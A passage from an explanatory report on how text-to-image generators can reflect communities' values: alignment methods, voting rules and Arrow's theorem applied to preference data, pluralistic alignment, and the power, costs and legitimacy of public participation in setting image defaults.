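| Filtering | Medium: a few hundred ratings, plus extra pictures for every request | High: the developer can switch it off | Can follow an overall judgment, but only selects from what the generator already draws |
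| Prompt rewriting | Low: a few sentences of instructions | High | Can keep people's own words, but depends on the generator following them |
| Written rules | Low to write; applying them costs as much as the method used | High for the text, lower once a model has trained on it | People can read and dispute them, but vague words leave staff or models to decide |

Tuning mostly takes people's time. At the 15 to 30 seconds per comparison estimated in the LIVS instructions, the 42,235 comparisons that the team collected before cleaning would have taken roughly 180 to 350 hours, while the training ran on one GPU. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) rates DPO as sensitive to differences between its training pairs and later use, so ratings of Montreal parks may do little to improve images of hospital corridors.

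Jiang and colleagues' method could let a city weaken or undo tuning without retraining the model if residents disliked the results. At each denoising step, the method takes the original model's prediction and adds *w* times the difference between the tuned and original predictions. Setting *w* to 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the tuned one, and values in between weaken the change. But *w* scales all the tuned preferences together, so the city couldn't use it to reduce the emphasis on invitingness while keeping the emphasis on accessibility.

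Filtering takes little work to set up but may waste a lot of pictures. In Johnson and colleagues' sample, 40% of the guide cane pictures and 8% of the notetaker pictures were acceptable, so even with a perfect filter, the generator would have to make an average of 2.5 pictures to get an acceptable cane and 12.5 to get an acceptable notetaker. None of the snake boat pictures were acceptable, so the developer would need to train the generator on real photographs of the boat, which people in Kerala could supply.

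Rewriting has the same limit. Adding "with ramps" to a prompt would not have fixed the picture of the Montreal mall, because the prompt already included ramps. Rewriting is much better at setting proportions. If the public voted that 14% of pictured nurses should be men, the rewriter could add "male" to a random 14% of the prompts that don't specify the nurse's sex. A filter that checks one picture at a time can't do this. The rewriter's instructions also need the kind of exceptions that Google left out when it tuned Gemini.

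A written rule changes no pictures until a developer uses it to train the generator, filter images or rewrite prompts. Its main advantage is that the people whose values it expresses can check it. The wheelchair user in Montreal can read "every public building has a step-free entrance" and say whether that is what she meant, but she can't inspect a tuned generator's weights and would learn little from a label such as "right-hand picture preferred". The developer can then use the same rule in the prompt rewriter and the filter, and count how many malls in the generated pictures still have stairs at the door.

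## What can be done when stakeholders disagree?

Hardly anyone would vote for stairs at the entrance of an accessible mall, but people disagree about most defaults. For the prompt "a family at dinner", suppose a developer asks a large group of people to choose between three:

- X: a household from the user's own region
- Y: varied households from around the world
- Z: ask the user first what kind of family they mean

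Forty percent of participants rank the options X, Y, Z from best to worst, 35% rank them Y, Z, X, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. In head-to-head votes, X beats Y by 65 to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. Each participant's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences are circular, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the developer adopts as the default, at least 60% of participants would prefer one specific alternative.

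The result therefore depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Each person votes for one option | X, with 40% |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first choices (Z) and pass its votes on | X, by 65 to 35 over Y |
| Borda | 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second, 0 for a last | Y, with 110 points to X's 105 and Z's 85 |
| Copeland | Count the head-to-head votes each option wins | A three-way tie |
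| Maximal lottery | Draw at random, with odds that no other option or mixture beats on average | X 50%, Z 30%, Y 20% |

Y wins under Borda's rule but is the least likely to win the lottery. The developer could also hold two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. Whoever sets the order can then choose the default without changing any ballots, because Z wins if the first vote is X against Y, X wins if it is Y against Z, and Y wins if it is Z against X.

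These numbers were chosen to produce a cycle, but voting rules can disagree just as much on other rankings. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules produce three different winners.

### The voting rule inside a scorer

A developer that trains a scorer on people's choices is in effect using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that an ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer ranks options in the same order as Borda's rule if every pair is compared equally often.

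Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give a short proof. Training reaches its best result when no small change to any option's score would lower the loss. For X, this happens when

σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)) + σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Z)) = P(X preferred to Y) + P(X preferred to Z)

The left side is the number of wins the scorer predicts for X, and the right side is the number X actually gets, 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05. Y actually gets 1.10 wins and Z gets 0.85. Multiplying these totals by 100 gives the Borda points. If an option's comparison with itself counts as half a win, every option is compared with the same three options, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. An option with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score.

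In the dinner example, the scores come to about 0.13 for Y, 0.07 for X and −0.20 for Z. The scorer predicts that 52% of people would choose Y over X, although 65% choose X. It has to be wrong about at least one pair, because scores on a single scale can't represent preferences that form a cycle.

Training without a scorer doesn't avoid the problem of stakeholder disagreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences, including those that train directly on the preferences, contains some collective decision rule.

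A developer can also change the rule by accident while preparing its data. If it keeps only the majority's answer to each comparison, as many developers of text models do, the scorer follows Copeland's rule instead, according to Halpern and colleagues. The dinner vote would then be a tie.

Adding a near-copy of one option can also change which option leads. Suppose the developer adds a second version of Y that people find almost identical to the original. Y beats the new version only half the time, while X beats it by 65 to 35. X now has 1.70 wins and Y has 1.60, so X takes the lead even though nobody has changed their mind.

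Image generators constantly make near-copies. In Montreal, Mushkani and colleagues picked the most different pictures for each prompt, partly to avoid comparisons between similar ones, and this also gives some protection against this effect. Another remedy in the survey gives less weight to options that have many close neighbours, but someone has to define "close". Software might treat a Punjabi dinner and a Bengali dinner as near-copies when families in Lahore and Dhaka would probably disagree.

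A scorer of this kind also does not learn how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out grants for poorer students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. They warn that following the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

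If each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same in the data as one split evenly between opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions about people's preferences. A developer should therefore at least record which choices came from the same rater, and it can do this without storing names.

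All of this assumes unlimited comparisons and a scorer that can give each option any score. Real scorers also have to score pictures that nobody has rated, which can make matters worse. The survey describes a proof that a simplified scorer of this kind can rank one output below another even when every rater prefers the first.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings:

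- produce a consistent collective ranking, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z
- rank X above Y whenever everyone does
- order X and Y only by how people rank those two, whatever they think of Z
- avoid making one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail

Borda's rule breaks the condition about Z. Suppose 10% of all participants, a quarter of those who rank the dinner options X, Y, Z, switch to X, Z, Y. Nobody has changed their preference between X and Y, but Y falls to 100 points and X wins with 105.

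Those people could also switch on purpose, pretending to dislike Y to help X. But if more than half of X's supporters did this, Z would win, even though Z is their last choice. Conitzer and colleagues note that under every reasonable voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out fair group decisions. The usual lesson, which Conitzer and colleagues also draw, is to relax the condition that the group's ranking of two options can't depend on how people rank a third. This leaves many usable rules. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule meets all the conditions. It also applies only to rankings, so a developer that collects ratings of how much people care can use other methods, provided that one person's 4 means roughly the same as another's.

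Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws the stronger conclusion that no unique voting protocol can align AI systems universally by democratic means. Because the theorem leaves developers without a perfect rule, they have reason to choose one openly rather than give up on voting. Mishra's most practical recommendation is that developers disclose their voting rule in each model's documentation.

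Mishra also applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can always let at least two people each decide a private matter of their own and also respect every unanimous preference. Mishra infers that a single model can't satisfy every user's private wishes, such as not to see certain stereotypes, and suggests building models for narrower groups.

But Sen's conflict arises mainly when people have preferences about one another's private matters. If nobody minds what a stranger's picture of dinner looks like, each user can have a different one, but people do mind when the picture shows them.

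### Three kinds of pluralism, in pictures

A developer can give different people different pictures. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect conflicting values. The researchers wrote mainly about text models but say the definitions also cover images.

An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a request. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable. A text model can describe several views in one reply, but an image generator asked for a family at dinner would need to return several pictures, and a set of four would still leave out most kinds of household. Someone also has to decide which pictures are reasonable.

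A steerable model follows a particular perspective or attribute, for example by drawing "a Tamil family at dinner" in a way Tamil families would recognise. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, in which the model follows one user's values. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. A generator that showed every Tamil family eating from banana leaves would misrepresent many of them, even though it was following its instructions.

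A distributional model gives one answer at a time, but its answers vary in the same proportions as those of a chosen population. For pictures of a family meal, this could mean matching how families eat or which pictures people would like to see. If 5% of households ate on the floor but 20% of people would choose a picture of it, the first version would show it in 5% of pictures and the second in 20%. The developer has to say which it is matching, and for which country.

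Ordinary tuning can reduce this kind of variety. Sorensen and colleagues compared older text models before and after tuning. In almost every comparison, the tuned model's answers to survey questions were further from the public's.

The dinner ballot was partly a choice between these forms of pluralism. Z is steerable, and Y is Overton if the user gets several pictures and distributional if the user gets one. The participants therefore disagree about how to deal with disagreement, and a developer that picks one of these forms sides with some participants over others.

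### Several scorers instead of one

To vary its pictures in proportion to people's preferences, a developer has to learn how those preferences are distributed. Dividing people by age or ethnicity can miss disagreements within each group. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several scorers on everyone's choices, without group labels, and give each scorer a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the scorers that rate one output higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

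Three scorers, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, would be enough to reproduce the 65%, 75% and 60% majorities in the dinner example exactly. A single scorer that always ranks the same option in a pair higher can't do this. Its best ranking, X, Y, Z, has an average squared error of (0.35² + 0.25² + 0.60²) / 3, or about 0.18.

The paper's main result is that a small set of scorers is enough for any number of users. To keep the average squared error below ε, the developer needs a number of scorers proportional to 1/ε, so a hundred million users require no more scorers than a thousand for the same guaranteed accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even in simple cases, so the researchers add scorers one at a time and train each on the errors left by the earlier ones.

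In tests on four text datasets, two to four scorers matched the split in people's preferences better than any single fixed scorer could, and the gains tapered off at around six. A developer can tune a separate generator to each scorer and choose a generator at random for each request, according to the scorers' weights. The paper suggests using this approach for text-to-image generation, but the team did not test it on images.

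The method needs several people's judgments of the same outputs. Pick-a-Pic is a poor fit because people judged pictures made from their own prompts. DIVE is a better fit because many people rated each picture. Rastogi and colleagues measured overall agreement of 0.24 among those raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single average score would hide most of that disagreement.

Comparing pictures in pairs also doesn't always show which ones are people's favourites. Suppose people split 50–50 on every pair of three pictures, A, B and C. This happens if half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. It also happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so that A is nobody's favourite. Because the comparisons are the same in both cases, a calibrated set could favour a picture that nobody would put first.

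Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove the scorers that disagree most with the population without losing too much calibration. This could remove a scorer that favours degrading pictures, but it could also remove one that reflects how a small community wants its own dinners to be shown, because the test measures how unusual a scorer's preferences are, not how harmful they are.

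### Four answers and two difficult cases

A developer can negotiate one default, vary the output, adopt a standard for each community, or offer personal settings. All four options have to stay within the limits of consent and law, even if stakeholders vote otherwise.

Two cases show where they differ. In the focus groups described earlier, a Dalit scholar objected that a picture of a Dalit family at Diwali showed an upper-caste celebration. Suppose most Indian participants again prefer a picture of an upper-caste home for the prompt "a Dalit family at dinner", but the Dalit participants, one in six of the total, don't want that picture to represent their homes. In the other case, a user wants every family picture to show the mother serving while the men eat.

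**One negotiated default** gives everyone a policy they can read and argue about. Participants can also invent options while negotiating, such as showing varied households from the user's own region. But *Mission Impossible*, a paper on text models, argues that no single policy can satisfy groups with conflicting moral judgments about the same case, and that combining their views can produce a policy that suits none of them.

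The Dalit participants would lose a simple majority vote, and they would probably lose on average scores too. If they give a picture of an upper-caste home 1 and a picture of a home they recognise 4, while everyone else gives the same pictures 5 and 3, the averages are about 4.3 and 3.2. The developer could instead choose the picture with the highest minimum score, a rule that Sorensen and colleagues include among their options for combining ratings. The recognisable home would then win, because its lowest score is 3 and the upper-caste home's is 1.

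But users who want stereotypes could exploit the same rule by forming a group and giving a 1 to every picture without them. The developer would have to decide whose low scores deserve this protection. The Dalit participants have a good claim to it because the picture shows them, while the other users only want to look at it.

**Varied output** works well for "a family at dinner", because many different households fit the prompt. It works badly for "a Dalit family at dinner" if the developer matches the mix of pictures to everyone's preferences, because five pictures in six would show the home that the Dalit participants reject. The variety should come from differences among Dalit families. The user who wants the mother to serve will sometimes get that picture and can keep generating until he does.

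**A standard for each community** gives the Dalit participants the most control over the prompt that names them. Conitzer and colleagues compare using several AI systems to friends splitting up between restaurants because a minority would hate the majority's choice. They also warn that splitting can divide people unnecessarily. A single picture can include people from two communities. If it shows a Dalit woman having dinner with her upper-caste in-laws, neither community's standard settles how the home should look. Members of one community can also disagree, so the developer still needs a voting rule.

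A community's standard should probably be a default that users can override. If it were binding, a historian couldn't generate an image of a Dalit family being made to eat apart from other guests. A user who wants a stereotype could also override the default, but he would have to type what he wants, and the developer could then apply its refusal rules to the request.

**Personal settings** suit the user but do the least for the people in the pictures. A Dalit user could correct the pictures she sees, but a textbook editor's settings would determine what thousands of pupils see. New users have no settings, so the developer would still have to choose a default.

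Personal settings would suit the user who wants stereotypes, especially if the generator learned those settings from his choices, because he would never have to ask for anything. After he picked enough pictures of mothers serving dinner, the generator might also start putting women in serving roles in offices and hospitals. Halpern and colleagues cite the risk of reinforcing biases and creating echo chambers as a reason to use a few scorers instead of one for every user. Sorensen and colleagues favour customisation within an acceptable range but leave open where its limits should be.

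A reasonable limit would be to let users save settings for picture style, their region and their own household, but not for how other groups look or behave. A user could still request "a mother serving dinner to her family" and get it, since many mothers do serve dinner, but would have to specify this each time. Otherwise, the generator would use its ordinary default for families.

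## How much power do participants have?

Participants' power depends on what the developer has to do with their answers. A developer can count votes by the fairest rule available and still ignore the result. Two scales help to describe how much power participants have.

The older scale comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks residents' involvement in American urban programmes on eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or talk them out of their objections. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents hear about a plan, comment on it, or get a few seats on a committee that can outvote them. Arnstein called these three tokenism. Residents can bargain with officials or overrule them only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

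Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, define six Democracy Levels for AI:

- L0: the developer decides alone.
- L1: a democratic process informs the developer, which chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- L2: the process produces a finished decision, such as the wording of a rule. The developer must carry it out unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand.
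- L3: the decision is binding, as long as it is feasible.
- L4: binding processes start automatically when a set condition is met.
- L5: democratic bodies also control when and how such processes take place.

One company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because Meta has to comply, but at L1 when it gives advice on policy. They place Anthropic's public constitution at L1. Anthropic later used one of the constitution's clauses to train a released model, but it had not decided in advance how it would accept or reject the public's statements.

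Ovadya and colleagues did not rate the four processes in this table, so the placements are inferences from how each one worked.

| Process | Arnstein's ladder | Democracy Level |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rating | Consultation at most | L0 |
| Community Library | Partnership over the photographs, consultation over generators | At most L1 for generators |
| LIVS | Between consultation and partnership | L1 |
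| OpenAI's public input | Consultation | L1 |

Paid raters have the least power over decisions. Their ratings can change a generator greatly, but the developer chooses the prompts and criteria, and it can discard the ratings or collect new ones from other people. Raters also may not be giving their own opinions. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), a paper on text models, cites research in which annotators tended to prioritize what they believed were the client's norms over their own views. If image raters do the same, a developer that hires raters from many groups will learn less about those groups than it expects.

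The three disability organisations had real control over the Community Library. They chose the photographs, the words used to describe their own members and the rules on consent. The lead for blind learners agreed with members to leave out photographs of strangers and to ask permission from anyone they knew. The American lead asked adults for pictures from their childhood, which avoided the need for a guardian's consent. She could also tell donors who asked that she, not the researchers, would decide how to describe their photographs.

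But Microsoft's researchers chose to focus on dwarfism and blindness, after two disability experts reviewed pictures from 662 prompts and found particularly poor results for those groups. They also designed the library's structure of themes to suit model training, and Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced how the communities defined good representation. The researchers did adapt the structure when asked, for instance by letting the American organisation use three themes instead of five. The paper mentions no commitment by Microsoft to change a generator in return.

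In LIVS, Montreal residents named the concepts and helped refine them into six criteria, which goes beyond consultation. The researchers then told raters to disregard people in the pictures, even though the project's definition of diversity included people. At L2, researchers can make such a change only under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand, so the project belongs at L1.

OpenAI's staff chose the prompts for its public input project and decided which proposals to adopt. When reviewing the proposals, they weighed participants' preferences against OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way and the practical limits of deployment. These are sensible considerations, but to reach L2, OpenAI would have had to announce beforehand which of them could be a reason to reject a proposal.

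A higher level of participation isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to a process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants can lock in a bad decision. A binding Inclusive.AI ballot, for example, would have given a poorly matched group a say in how a generator shows nurses. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), based on interviews in a local European newsroom, argues against treating participation as a single ladder, because people's roles and workloads affect how much they can take on. A blind teacher with a full timetable may want the power to block a bad default but not want to sit on a committee.

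Ovadya and colleagues don't settle which decisions deserve a high level, but they see a stronger case when a decision affects third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects justify the cost of the process. Defaults for how groups are depicted clearly meet the first two conditions, since nobody can opt out of the pictures other people generate. It is harder to show that the effects of any single default justify the cost.

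### Participation-washing

Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of participation-washing, in which companies present cheap or free labour as community involvement while giving the community no real influence. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes two related practices. One is recruiting whoever is easiest to reach, often educated people who are comfortable with technology, and claiming that they represent a community. The other is consulting people mainly to legitimise a product the company has already decided to build.

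The charge is hard to prove because it partly concerns motives, and a company can consult people sincerely and still change nothing. It is also hard to refute. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) found no consensus on minimum standards for judging participatory projects and no single goal that such projects share, so a developer can describe almost any contact with outsiders as participation.

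Participants have had little power in most projects. Delgado, Madaio and Yang (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. According to Thieme and colleagues' summary of the results, most projects only consulted people, asking them to state their preferences once or to help with the user interface. By the time a team is designing an interface, it has usually decided what the system is for and which data to train it on.

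Later studies examine what happens to people's answers. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) reports interviews with 18 "participation brokers", who bring affected people into projects and turn their contributions into a form models can use. The brokers struggled to fit messy, contextual information into structured data. The LIVS team also lost detail when it reduced slider ratings on several criteria to a single winner. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) review projects that aim at social justice in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critique of participation in public services, cites their review on the exhaustion people feel when institutions collect their testimony and then don't respond.

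### When does rating count as participation?

People interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) counted contributing data and moderating content as participation, a definition that the paper observes can include almost everyone who uses the internet. A photographer whose pictures a company scraped would then be a participant, even if she had never heard of the company. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) agrees with critics that such contributors typically lack recognition, payment and meaningful influence over the system.

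*Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, uses a narrower definition of participation. It excludes projects that only use public data, and user tests that have no influence on decisions. Under this definition, a photographer whose work was scraped is not a participant, nor is someone who compares two pictures for a developer that has already chosen which model to release.

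Between these definitions lies the ordinary rater, whose answers do influence a model. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a study of annotation workshops, suggests a way to place such people by dividing annotation into separate jobs:

- defining the labels
- designing the form
- choosing the data
- applying the labels
- resolving disagreements
- deciding how the work is organised
- shaping what happens to the data afterwards

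Raters normally do only the fourth job, scoring pictures. In LIVS, residents also helped with the first, and they wrote some of the prompts used to generate the pictures. The library's leads defined their themes, chose the photographs and settled disagreements with members. The last job, deciding how answers may be used, probably matters most for power, because a rater who can forbid the use of her answers to build a filter has some control over the developer, unlike one who can only score pictures.

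Not everyone wants all seven jobs, and the workshops' organisers argue that participants should be able to choose how deeply they get involved. Deeper involvement can also be more intrusive. For *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked annotators to reflect on how their own position and experiences affected their labels. The answers revealed uncertainty and changes of perspective that a list of demographic categories would have missed, but giving them was emotionally demanding. A blind rater, for example, shouldn't have to describe a humiliating experience to explain why they gave a picture a 1. The paper recommends protecting annotators' anonymity and respecting limits on what they disclose.

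### One generator, many uses

Participants in a Montreal workshop can discuss parks because they know what the pictures are for, but no workshop can cover everything that people will ask ChatGPT to draw. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Harini Suresh and colleagues argue that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model meant for every purpose. They propose moving much of the participation to a particular field, such as journalism or clinical care, or to a particular use, where people can foresee the likely harms. Many products in the same field can then share the results.

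The projects on image generators partly support this. The most detailed standards came from narrow settings, such as public spaces in one city or one organisation's members. A field can also have a customer with bargaining power. For example, a textbook publisher could refuse to buy a generator that fails the Kenyan organisation's standard for classrooms, while the organisation on its own can only complain.

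Mushkani (2026) develops this idea for cities in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes the LIVS project. Mushkani argues that residents should have a right to know when a city uses AI in public space, to take part with real power, to get documents they can understand and to contest the results. The city would write matching terms into its contracts with suppliers, including access for auditors and dates for reviewing or ending a system. Residents would be involved from framing the problem through to maintaining the system.

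To handle disagreement, Mushkani's thesis also recommends that a city treat neutral judgments as a matter for public decision instead of forcing them into training. About half of the judgments in the final LIVS comparison were neutral. A planning department that tunes its own generator could follow this recommendation. But a city's contract would cover only the systems it buys, so a property developer could still generate pictures of a proposed square with another company's model.

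That gap is wider for depicted groups than for residents of a city. Pictures of blind Kenyans can appear in textbooks, charity appeals, advertisements and jokes, and no organisation has the staff to negotiate separately in each field. Most of those pictures come from general-purpose products, and the developer controls what these draw by default and what they refuse, so a publisher can't loosen a filter that blocks its prompt. Nor can a community choose a good picture of a snake boat if the generator never produces one.

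Half of the argument therefore holds for image generators. Communities and fields are the right places to work out what a good picture looks like, but some decisions have to shape the general model. A developer could commit to using a community's standard whenever a prompt names that community, within limits set in advance. That would be L2 for a narrow set of pictures, and the developer would not need to foresee every use.

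### What taking part costs

Participants may have to look at insulting pictures of themselves. Thieme and colleagues cite researchers who warn that red teaming can exploit marginalised people by asking them to elaborate on their marginalisation, and that the work can harm their mental health. The share of red-teaming students in Phagwara who used the counsellor is too high to treat support as optional, though it doesn't show how many students the pictures upset.

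Someone also has to explain the project to the community and earn its trust. Thieme and colleagues point to this work in projects such as World Wide Dishes, a dataset of food from many regions. In their own project, members worried that bullies might use their photographs or that a generator might reproduce their faces. The leads had to address these worries, using briefing material from the researchers, and were contracted for the time this took. A budget that pays only for each photograph or rating would leave this work unpaid.

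People may also give away knowledge that others profit from. In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of cultural artefacts for a technology company. The company pays her once, improves its generator and puts it behind a paywall. Her neighbours must pay for pictures that her work made possible, and only those with a good enough internet connection can use the product. A textbook publisher that used to pay Vietnamese advisers may decide it no longer needs them. Better pictures of Vietnamese people also make impersonations more convincing.

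Thuy is fictional, so her case doesn't show how often this happens. Dalal and colleagues base her case on their own experience of such projects. They want companies to keep involving marginalised groups but to be more honest about who benefits. They cite media scholars who found that representation alone doesn't change a group's material circumstances, although the usual promise is that better pictures will improve how society treats the people in them.

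Developers and researchers have tried three main safeguards. Pay is the simplest, and a contract for three months' work is better than a voucher for an hour's work. But a single payment gives participants no share of what a company later earns from their knowledge.

Participants have more power when they control the data. *Voices in the Loop* lists some signs of this control that appear in public documents, such as licensing terms, policies on consent and redaction, and committees that decide who gets access. A community could use a licence to admit textbook publishers and exclude advertisers. The disability organisations' contracts instead required them to release their libraries publicly, which stops one company from keeping the photographs to itself but makes unwelcome uses harder to prevent. Even a strict licence is hard to enforce while outsiders can't inspect a generator's training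 pictures.

Screening spares participants the worst pictures, but it distorts the results. Suppose that 10 of a generator's 100 pictures are degrading and would each score 1, while the other 90 average 4. The true average is 3.7. If staff remove nine of the degrading pictures before anyone rates them, the average rises to almost 4.0, and the generator looks better than it is. The distortion grows with the number of degrading pictures a generator makes, so it can also hide the difference between two generators. Researchers can correct for this by publishing the number of pictures they removed for each generator and counting each removed picture as a 1.

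Screeners may also miss what participants would find offensive. Microsoft's researchers tried to remove pictures that made people with dwarfism look like small children, but the leads still marked a few of the remaining pictures as infantilising. Thieme and colleagues suggest considering how much choice people have over seeing negative material. A project could describe a doubtful picture in words and let each rater decide whether to open it.

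### Checking a claim of participation

A company could turn any test of participation into a form that it fills in itself. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that more detailed measures of participation can make this problem worse, because the institution still decides what counts and filters out whatever doesn't fit its categories. Participants should therefore be able to publish their own answers to the following questions.

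Participants have more power if they can help set the agenda by adding a question or an option. The lead for blind learners could add farming to his library, but OpenAI's participants couldn't add a prompt. Participants also have more power if the process begins before the developer has chosen the model and the deadline.

A person should be able to withdraw a photograph or a rating before the developer trains on it, and a group should know what happens if it rejects the whole plan. If the group's refusal would change nothing, the developer is at most consulting it.

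**Does the developer publish its reasons?** OpenAI does fairly well, since it explained why it held back changes on political persuasion and erotica, and readers could dispute those reasons. The reference to "expert consultation" in Google's guidelines for Gemini doesn't give readers any reasons to assess.

**Do participants see the result?** Participants saw the most in LIVS, where residents compared the tuned generator with the original. OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals. The library's leads attended meetings where the researchers shared results, but the leads haven't yet seen a generator trained on their photographs.

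## Does participation produce trust and legitimacy?

A developer that lets outsiders help set its rules usually hopes that people will trust the result more. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review of published guidance, lists 16 organisations that recommend involving stakeholders to increase public understanding and trust. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* gives the usual reason, which is that people trust processes they understand and can influence. But a typical project involves a few hundred people at most, while a popular image generator has many millions of users, so this reason applies much more to the participants than to everyone else.

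### Four things that can come apart

Suppose a developer asks 200 wheelchair users how its image generator should show people like them. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the generator or its developer, and trustworthiness is whether the generator or developer deserves that reliance. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the developer has the right to decide how wheelchair users look in its pictures. Normative legitimacy is whether the developer has that right, judged by argument rather than opinion.

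The developer could run friendly workshops after finishing its model, then release the model unchanged. Participants who didn't know this might trust the company more, though it would be no more trustworthy. If another developer adopted everything the 200 people asked for but mentioned it only deep in a system card, its generator would deserve more trust, but hardly anyone would know.

Trust and perceived legitimacy can also diverge. A Hindu couple may trust Google's generator to draw a wedding well and still think Google has no right to decide what a Hindu wedding looks like. Conversely, many citizens accept their parliament's right to pass a law that they expect to work badly. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020) warned that voters may reject even a fair, transparent and effective automated system because they see it as illegitimate.

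Political scientists also distinguish several sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from people's influence over a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems well. The distinction became important in debates about the European Union, whose institutions answer to voters partly through national governments but could point to results such as the common market. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the way an institution makes and applies its rules. In the wheelchair example, input legitimacy would come from the 200 people's influence, throughput legitimacy from published reasons and a working complaints procedure, and output legitimacy from pictures of wheelchairs that somebody could use.

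People may want input mainly because they expect it to improve the output. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax. The tax went to organisations on a list of ten, and the recipient was chosen at random by default. Participants could pay a small amount to vote on the recipient instead, and the researchers varied how much influence each vote had. The more influence people had, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax.

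But most participants also believed, correctly, that the others would vote for organisations that they, too, found acceptable. Engel concludes that they were mainly trying to send the money where they wanted it to go. This is a warning for developers who offer minorities a vote, because wheelchair users, for example, have much less reason to value voting if they expect people without disabilities to outvote them.

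### Being heard and being ignored

Research on the psychology of fair procedures began with courtroom disputes. *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, reported experiments in which students took part in simulated hearings. In some, each side controlled the presentation of its own case, as in an American court. In others, an investigator working for the decision-maker gathered the evidence. Students tended to consider the first procedure fairer, whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the process from control over the decision, and found that people would let a third party decide as long as they could present their own case. They thought people valued control over the process because it helped them get a fair result.

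Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested that explanation in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 students a clerical task with a production goal. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest. But those who commented afterwards, when they could no longer change the goal, still rated it fairer than those who could not comment did.

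People seem to value being heard partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect. This complicates using trust as evidence of real participation, because a developer could hold its workshop after finishing the generator and still gain some trust.

The benefit of participation may not last if the developer keeps ignoring what people say. In an experiment by Robert Folger (1977), boys worked for a supposed manager who gave them an unfairly small share of the pay. Only some could tell the manager what they thought of the split. The share grew over several rounds for some boys and stayed low for others. The chance to comment helped when pay improved, but could cause resentment when pay stayed low. Psychologists later named this the frustration effect.

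These disputes were small and artificial, and an adult who has spent three months choosing photographs has more at stake than a student with a production goal. Folger's result is probably most relevant to developers that return to the same organisation for every new model. A first consultation may earn goodwill even if nothing changes, but by the third, the organisation's members can check whether their earlier requests were met.

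### What participants in AI projects report

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, often for convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients more evenly.

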